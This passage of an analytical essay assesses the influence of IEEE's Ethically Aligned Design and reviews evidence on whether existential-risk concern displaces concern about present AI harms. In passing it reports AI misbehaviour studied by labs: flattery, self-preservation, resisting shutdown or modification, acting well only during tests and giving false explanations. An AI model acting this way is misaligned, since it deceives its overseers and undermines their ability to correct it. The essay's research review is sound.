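None of this shows that IEEE changed the framework. NIST published the final version in January 2023 after hearing from many organisations, and a passage that matched one of IEEE's requests could have come from any of them. The framework is also voluntary, so a company can endorse it without changing its practices.

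### Companies, and IEEE itself

IBM referred to *Ethically Aligned Design* in *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, a 26-page guide for designers that is much easier to read than IEEE's report. One of its examples is a team building an AI assistant for a hotel. According to Desmond, IBM advised the team to interview people face to face about what they need, learn from feedback and let guests turn the assistant off. This is sensible advice of the kind IEEE was giving. Francesca Rossi connected the two organizations, since she worked at IBM and co-chaired IEEE's committee on embedding values. There is no public evidence that an IBM product changed as a result.

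When Desmond asked for an example of the report's effect, Havens mentioned AJung Moon, a roboticist who studies the ethics of robots and who sat on the initiative's own executive committee. As an example of data agency, he named Private Kit: Safe Paths, a contact-tracing app from the MIT Media Lab that let people share their location data without a central authority. The app fits IEEE's principle well, but Havens did not say its developers had used the report, and they could easily have cared about privacy without it.

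In *IEEE launches Ethically Aligned Design, First Edition*, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch welcomed the report as an important step towards standards and certification for automated decisions. That description proved fair, because the report's clearest effects were inside IEEE. By its own account, the Global Initiative had inspired 14 standards projects by 2019, along with ten online courses, a certification programme, a glossary of more than 200 pages and a consortium to bring the report into university teaching.

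The First Edition also credits eight of the 14 standards projects to particular committees, four to the committee on personal data and one each to the committees on general principles, design methods, affective computing and well-being. It credits none to the AGI committee. For the project on fail-safe design, the closest to that committee's concerns, it lists only the support of IEEE's Reliability Society.

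Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, called the Global Initiative the technical community's most prominent effort on AI ethics, but they doubted that prominent ethical statements do much. In their view, ethical discussion far removed from the people building a technology has "hardly any effect in practice". They thought discussion closer to those people could change what an organisation does, but only if it was narrow and pragmatic. They also warned that strong claims about right and wrong can backfire, because people resist what feels like outside pressure.

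This argument is not an experimental result, but it agrees with the little evidence available. McNamara and colleagues found no measurable effect from ACM's general code, while the detailed method of IEEE 7000 at least led people to list more possible harms. By this reasoning, the general principles were too distant from readers' work to change much, and the AGI chapter was even more distant because most of its readers did not build advanced AI.

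### Review boards and triggers

AI companies and governments may have since done what the AGI chapter recommended, whether or not they read it. Four of its recommendations are specific enough to compare with their actions.

The chapter advised companies to set up boards of impartial experts and to decide in advance which events would trigger a special review. Setting such triggers in advance is now common. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish how they set such thresholds and how they use outside assessors. The law also mentions the risk that a model will get around its overseers, and it covers models that a company uses only internally,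 where ACM's rule on deployment has a gap.

Two of the committee's three triggers for review have close counterparts in AI companies' frameworks. Under its framework, OpenAI tracks whether its models can speed up the development of better AI, which resembles the committee's trigger for rapid self-improvement. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its own framework to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down, which corresponds to the committee's trigger for failures of corrigibility. The third trigger, performance dramatically better than expected, is harder to match, perhaps because AI companies now expect large improvements.

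A trigger is useful only if the company cannot change it. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But a competitor's recklessness does not make OpenAI's model safer, and doctors who stop a drug trial do so regardless of what other companies are doing.

The recommendation for impartial boards has made much less progress. OpenAI has a safety committee that can delay a release, but OpenAI set it up in 2024 with members of its own board. The EU expert group's draft had recommended considerably less than a board, advising developers to involve an internal and an external ethics expert.

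IEEE has no visible part in any of this, but one member of its committee does. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which in 2023 helped develop the idea of tying safeguards to capability thresholds. The committee evidently included people whose ideas companies would later adopt, but they reached those companies through their own organisations rather than through IEEE.

### Sharing research and protecting staff

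The committee wanted safety research to stay open and researchers at rival companies to be able to discuss safety problems. Those researchers now do so more than many people would have expected in 2016. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for traits such as flattering users and trying to preserve themselves, then published the results. Shortly before that, researchers from several competing laboratories wrote a joint paper on monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

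All of these arrangements are voluntary, and each company decides what to disclose to its rivals and the public. The most candid report of 2026 on a model's misbehaviour came from a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, after its own cybersecurity test went wrong.

Protection for staff who raise concerns has gone further in law. The California law bans retaliation against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or their managers, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened its own channel for confidential reports.

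The committee had asked for broader protection that would let researchers raise concerns with the wider research community, whereas the California law protects reports to officials and within the company. The law also covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who comes across a dangerous model while working on something else may have to rely on more general laws.

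The pressure for this protection came mostly from AI companies' own employees. In May 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose their equity unless they signed agreements not to criticise it. OpenAI dropped the practice, and the following month current and former employees of several AI companies published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. IEEE had asked NIST for rules on internal whistleblowing two years earlier, but there is no sign that this request influenced the California law.

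Axios reported in November 2026 that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI feared their companies' models were too unsafe to release. Such concerns do become public, which is some comfort, although the committee presumably hoped that employers would deal with them first.

### More safety work as systems improve

The committee's advice to put much more effort into safety as systems became more capable is the hardest of the four to check, because companies rarely publish what they spend on it. OpenAI did give a figure in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on aligning superintelligence, but it disbanded the team less than a year later.

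The Future of Life Institute, where Richard Mallah worked when he co-chaired the AGI committee, has asked outside experts to grade the leading AI companies. In its summer 2025 index, no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent loss of control of very capable systems. Companies might dispute the marks because the institute campaigns on this danger and chose what to grade, but only a very harsh panel would give good plans a D or worse.

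The UK AI Security Institute's test and the Axios report suggest that safety has not kept up with capability, but they provide little evidence about how much effort companies have made. Companies almost certainly spend far more on safety than they did in 2016, and could still have fallen behind because the systems improved faster. The committee wanted the effort to grow with the danger, and by that standard the record looks poor.

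### Global Initiative 2.0

IEEE responded to the new systems by renewing its Global Initiative as the Global Initiative 2.0. The initiative's most ambitious plan is a report, "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance". IEEE wants it to inspire a new approach in which developers build safety in from the start, under a "Safety First Principle", instead of merely reducing risks. IEEE still describes the report in the future tense, no published version could be found, and the working group's page lists no publications.

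The plans discuss large language models and generative AI at length. IEEE singles out their role in spreading disinformation and misinformation, and the effect on politics and trust, as the problem that needs "immediate and thoughtful attention." IEEE does not mention AGI or catastrophic risk, though it does invite people concerned with public safety and international security to take part.

The IEEE working group says that safety is well established in reliability engineering, but that people often misunderstand it when they apply it to systems that combine technology and society. This is true, and a clear account of the difference would help engineers and policymakers. But reliability is a poor guide to the AGI committee's main concern, because a system can pursue a badly specified objective with perfect reliability.

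The move away from "risk" could also make catastrophe harder to discuss. A company that puts "safety first" still has to decide which danger to work on first. When risk includes the severity of a harm, people can argue that a small chance of losing control of a powerful system deserves more work than a common mistake in a chatbot's answers. In its 2022 comments to NIST, IEEE SA had complained that the agency's definition of risk was too narrow and wanted it to take proper account of severity.

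## Whether attention to one kind of AI risk reduces attention to the other

Some people think *Ethically Aligned Design* diluted attention to catastrophic risk, and others think discussion of superintelligence distracted from people AI was already harming. Both views assume that attention to AI risk is limited, so more attention to one danger means less for another.

"Attention" can mean public concern, researchers' choice of topics, funding, officials' time, or the number of pages a committee gives a subject. A committee with a page limit has to cut pages on one subject to add pages on another, but a person who worries about deepfakes can also start worrying about extinction.

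### Whether worry runs out

According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources for worry, so becoming more worried about one threat makes them less worried about others. A rival hypothesis is that worry about one threat spills over to others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes the earlier evidence on both hypotheses as mixed.

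The COVID-19 pandemic was a good test of whether concern about one risk displaces concern about another, because it suddenly gave everyone a new worry. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found that as attention to the virus rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants considered climate change a bigger threat than the virus.

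People can apparently stop attending to a threat for a while without fearing it any less. This is reassuring about public opinion, but a temporary loss of attention can still be a problem for someone who needs a minister to read a report soon.

Two dangers from AI are more closely related than the dangers of a virus and climate change. News that AI might escape human control could make people trust all AI less, including the programs that decide on loans.

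### Three experiments with headlines

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were, or how great their impact would be.

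These are the effects of the existential headlines compared with no headlines:

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
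| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

(A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The adjustment allows for the large number of hypotheses the researchers tested.)

If existential headlines distracted people, the last six changes should be negative, but only one is. That change, in Study 2, narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and did not recur in the larger third study. The effect might still be real in Britain, since only Study 2 had British participants.

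The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or misinformation, but weaker evidence about the effects of months of news coverage. Participants also did not have to choose between the two kinds of harm, because they could give both the top score. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

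*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went further and took the results to show that headlines about existential risk clearly increase concern about immediate harm. Only the first study's result on capability supports a claim that strong.

### The opposite direction

These experiments are evidence against the complaint that attention to catastrophic risk reduces concern for people already harmed, at least as a claim about public opinion. They do not bear on the dilution argument, which depends on the reverse effect, that reading about privacy and bias makes people less concerned about catastrophe. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that a result in one direction need not hold in the other.

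Engineers may respond differently to the two kinds of risk because present harms often come with remedies, which may reassure them, unlike a headline about extinction.

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, one group read only headlines about immediate risks and then rated existential ones. The article plots that group's ratings but does not report a test of whether the headlines lowered concern about existential risk. The data are public, so someone could run that test. There seems to be no other experiment on this question. An experiment closer to the dispute would have some engineers read only the general chapters of *Ethically Aligned Design* and others read the AGI chapter as well, then ask both groups whether an off switch is enough.

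*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence, from a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, want to use everyday concerns to create demand for rules that would also reduce the larger dangers. They note that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

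This shows which messages move people, but not whether someone who campaigns about children and chatbots becomes less worried about losing control of AI. The polls they cite are mildly reassuring. About 60% of people said they were concerned about loss of control, and that share held steady while concern about job losses and deepfakes grew in some polls. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. For most of the public, each AI risk therefore probably competes for attention mainly with issues other than AI.

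The LessWrong post argues that political hostility to "ethics" has made even the word "safety" unwelcome to the American administration, so people who want to discuss extinction struggle to get a hearing. If so, work on present-day AI ethics harms efforts to prevent catastrophe by association, which could happen even if attention were unlimited. The post offers no data for this, but its argument resembles the worry of readers in 2016 that the sillier parts of Version 1 would discredit the AGI chapter.

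### Researchers who seldom meet

Research effort is more limited than worry, because time spent on one paper can't be spent on another. Two recent studies measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are from each other.

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to label papers and authors as safety, ethics or mixed, and examined who had co-written papers with whom. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 9.5% of papers were mixed.

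Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the fields as fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors joining a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence on a few people comes from the structure of the whole network rather than the divide between the fields. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% counted as mixed, which also makes the fields look less separate than the headline figure suggests.

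In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined whether AI ethics and AI safety papers engage with each other's ideas. They studied 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences, AIES and FAccT, and 1,780 safety papers from various sources. Three-quarters of the ethics papers never mentioned AI safety, and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned AI ethics. They classified 95.4% of all the papers as "disengagement". Of the other 163, 72 put the two sets of concerns side by side without connecting them, 59 brought them together, and 32 attacked the other side. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to do so.

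An AI model scored the papers, and the researchers checked 272 of them by hand. They agreed with the model only moderately at first, then read its reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the final agreement rate makes the method look slightly better than it is. "Disengagement" is also a harsh word for most of these papers, since someone who studies how robots explore safely and never mentions racial bias is probably specialising.

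Neither study shows that attention to one kind of AI risk reduces attention to the other. Two groups can ignore each other without drawing attention away from each other's work, and a specialist in adversarial attacks would not necessarily study welfare algorithms if safety research ended. A trade-off is more plausible among students, who can still choose either field, but neither study tracked people's choices.

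### Money and policymakers' time

A funder with a fixed budget has to choose between the two kinds of risk, but budgets can grow. In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November ten American foundations announced over $200 million for work on AI's present effects. These grants don't show what the foundations would have given without the warnings about extinction, but they are some evidence against the idea that such warnings were reducing funding for work on present harms.

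The fiercest arguments have been about policymakers' attention. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts in a reply. The House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

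One version of this argument is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract from real harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. It argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and could also have caused the worry about existential risk. The paper accepts that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and asking to regulate themselves.

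Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who once believed the distraction argument, has publicly said he was wrong. In remarks quoted in the LessWrong post, he distinguished individual opinions from the coalitions that lobby governments, and thought the argument failed for both. His main example was President Biden's executive order of October 2023. He thought the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other since then, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

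Subjects compete for time at a two-day summit more than they compete for space in an executive order, which can be any length. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects close to catastrophe and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness, so present harms did lose time. The organisers argued that other national and international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation, so less attention at one meeting need not mean less attention overall.

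*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, sensibly concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise, and to regulators' attention.

### Proposals for common ground

Several researchers have tried to show that concern about near-term AI risk need not compete with concern about long-term risk. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and thought they were arguing about the wrong thing.

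Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that people worried about AI's present problems and people worried about its long-term risks have selfish reasons to read each other's work. Policies and collaborations that begin with today's problems could shape what happens when AI is far more capable, so they should matter to the long-term group. The present-focused group could use the other's forecasting and contingency planning. Both authors had served on IEEE's committees for Version 1, which had similarly brought the two subjects together.

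The two kinds of risk may be more directly connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms from AI can make other existential risks worse. For instance, a country whose citizens no longer believe anything they read would probably handle a deadly pandemic badly.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the labels themselves caused some of the trouble, because they mix up four separate questions:

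- Capabilities: does the problem come from current AI or from much more advanced systems?
- Impacts: will the effects come soon or far in the future?
- Certainty: how well do people understand the problem?
- Extremity: how large could the harm be?

Some AI risks do not fit neatly under "near-term" or "long-term". A biased loan program uses current technology and is fairly well understood, but it could entrench inequality for generations. The autonomous weapons discussed in Version 1 did not require superintelligence, but they could still have started a catastrophic war. Clearer terms would prevent some pointless arguments, but people who understand each other may still compete for the same limited space in a document.

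*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) offered the most practical proposal. It borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example. Such agreements suit urgent decisions where nobody expects to settle the underlying dispute soon.

Researchers worried about different AI risks can support the same policy on publication. One might want AI laboratories to think carefully before publishing because criminals could misuse a language model, and another because of what openly available systems could do in thirty years. Stix and Maas also suggested military AI, disinformation, and protecting citizens from covert manipulation as areas for such agreement.

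They assumed that a united community has more influence than a divided one, and gave three historical cases in support. In the early 2000s, nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public and missed a chance to engage politicians. By contrast, scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those defences. Three chosen cases make the assumption plausible but cannot prove it as a general rule.

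Stix also coordinated the EU expert group whose draft guidelines drew on Version 2, so she knew how such documents come about. She and Maas warned that an agreement of this kind can break down when circumstances change, and can end a debate that would have led to a better policy. In the worst case, people may agree only on a vague principle, such as that developers should "ensure responsible AI development", and stop arguing without having settled on a policy.

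### Whether shared measures would prevent loss of control

The most serious difficulty is that the measures both sides can support may be the ones that do least to prevent catastrophe. The usual example is transparency, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found in both fields but with different meanings. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations that people can use, for instance to challenge a decision, while safety researchers mostly want to see inside a system well enough to monitor and control it. A care-home robot could explain every night visit to a resident's room without anyone knowing what goal its training had given it.

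Their figures suggest that this is common. None of the 59 papers that brought the fields together dealt with robustness to attack, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers did. Researchers agreed more easily on values and governance than on engineering.

A commenter on LessWrong put the objection more strongly, doubting that alignment can be solved "one bite at a time". On this view, someone who thinks the real problem is a racist chatbot will fix the chatbot and keep building more capable systems, and each fix removes a reason to slow down.

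The LessWrong post's own reply is that measures against ordinary harms are mostly neutral or helpful for existential risk, though some will not work on more capable systems. This is true of some measures but not others, and a fairly simple way to tell them apart is to ask whether the measure would still work if the system were acting against it.

| Measure | Use against present harms | If a capable system acted against it |
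|---|---|---|
| Explanations on request | A resident learns why the robot came in | The explanation could be false |
| Tests before release | They reveal bias and faults | The system might behave well only during tests |
| Protection for staff who report dangers | Engineers can report a faulty product | Still useful, if people notice the danger |
| Outside review boards with agreed triggers | They can stop a harmful project | Still useful, if the board acts in time |

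The last two depend mainly on people, so they carry over better. They could give people a chance to stop before building a superintelligence, though they would not align one. The AGI committee asked for both, and a privacy lawyer can support them without believing in superintelligence.

### What follows for a committee's document

When a document has a page limit, covering one kind of AI risk leaves less room for the other, whether or not public worry about one reduces worry about the other. *Ethically Aligned Design* had no obvious page limit. A consensus rule, however, can exclude a subject even when there is plenty of room.

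*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, shows how hard it would be to agree on priorities. Each expert chose, from 24 kinds of risk, the three that most concerned them for the years to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). An IEEE standard needs 75% approval from its balloting group, and no risk would come close to that if these experts were the group and each approved only their top three.

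Committees should therefore vote on measures without ranking the dangers, as Stix and Maas advise. A member who thinks AGI is a myth may still support protecting whistleblowers, but is unlikely to vote for a chapter on why AGI is coming. Voting only on measures would also reduce the temptation to settle for vague principles.

IEEE gave each subject its own committee, which is another way to avoid the argument. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "compartmentalized coexistence" and mention standards meetings as one place it happens. It lets people who disagree produce a document together, but a problem that belongs to two committees may be handled by neither. At IEEE, nobody was responsible for checking whether the embedding committee's "gateway" would hold against the kind of system the AGI committee described.

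Agreeing on measures without agreeing on the reasons for them also has a drawback, as with the First Edition's call for human control, because readers cannot tell when a measure is no longer enough. A committee that cannot agree on the reasons could still state, beside each measure, the conditions under which it would stop working. For example, it could say that the gateway protects people only while the system it checks cannot find a way around it. A sceptic about superintelligence could accept that statement, since accepting it does not require predicting whether anyone will build such a system.
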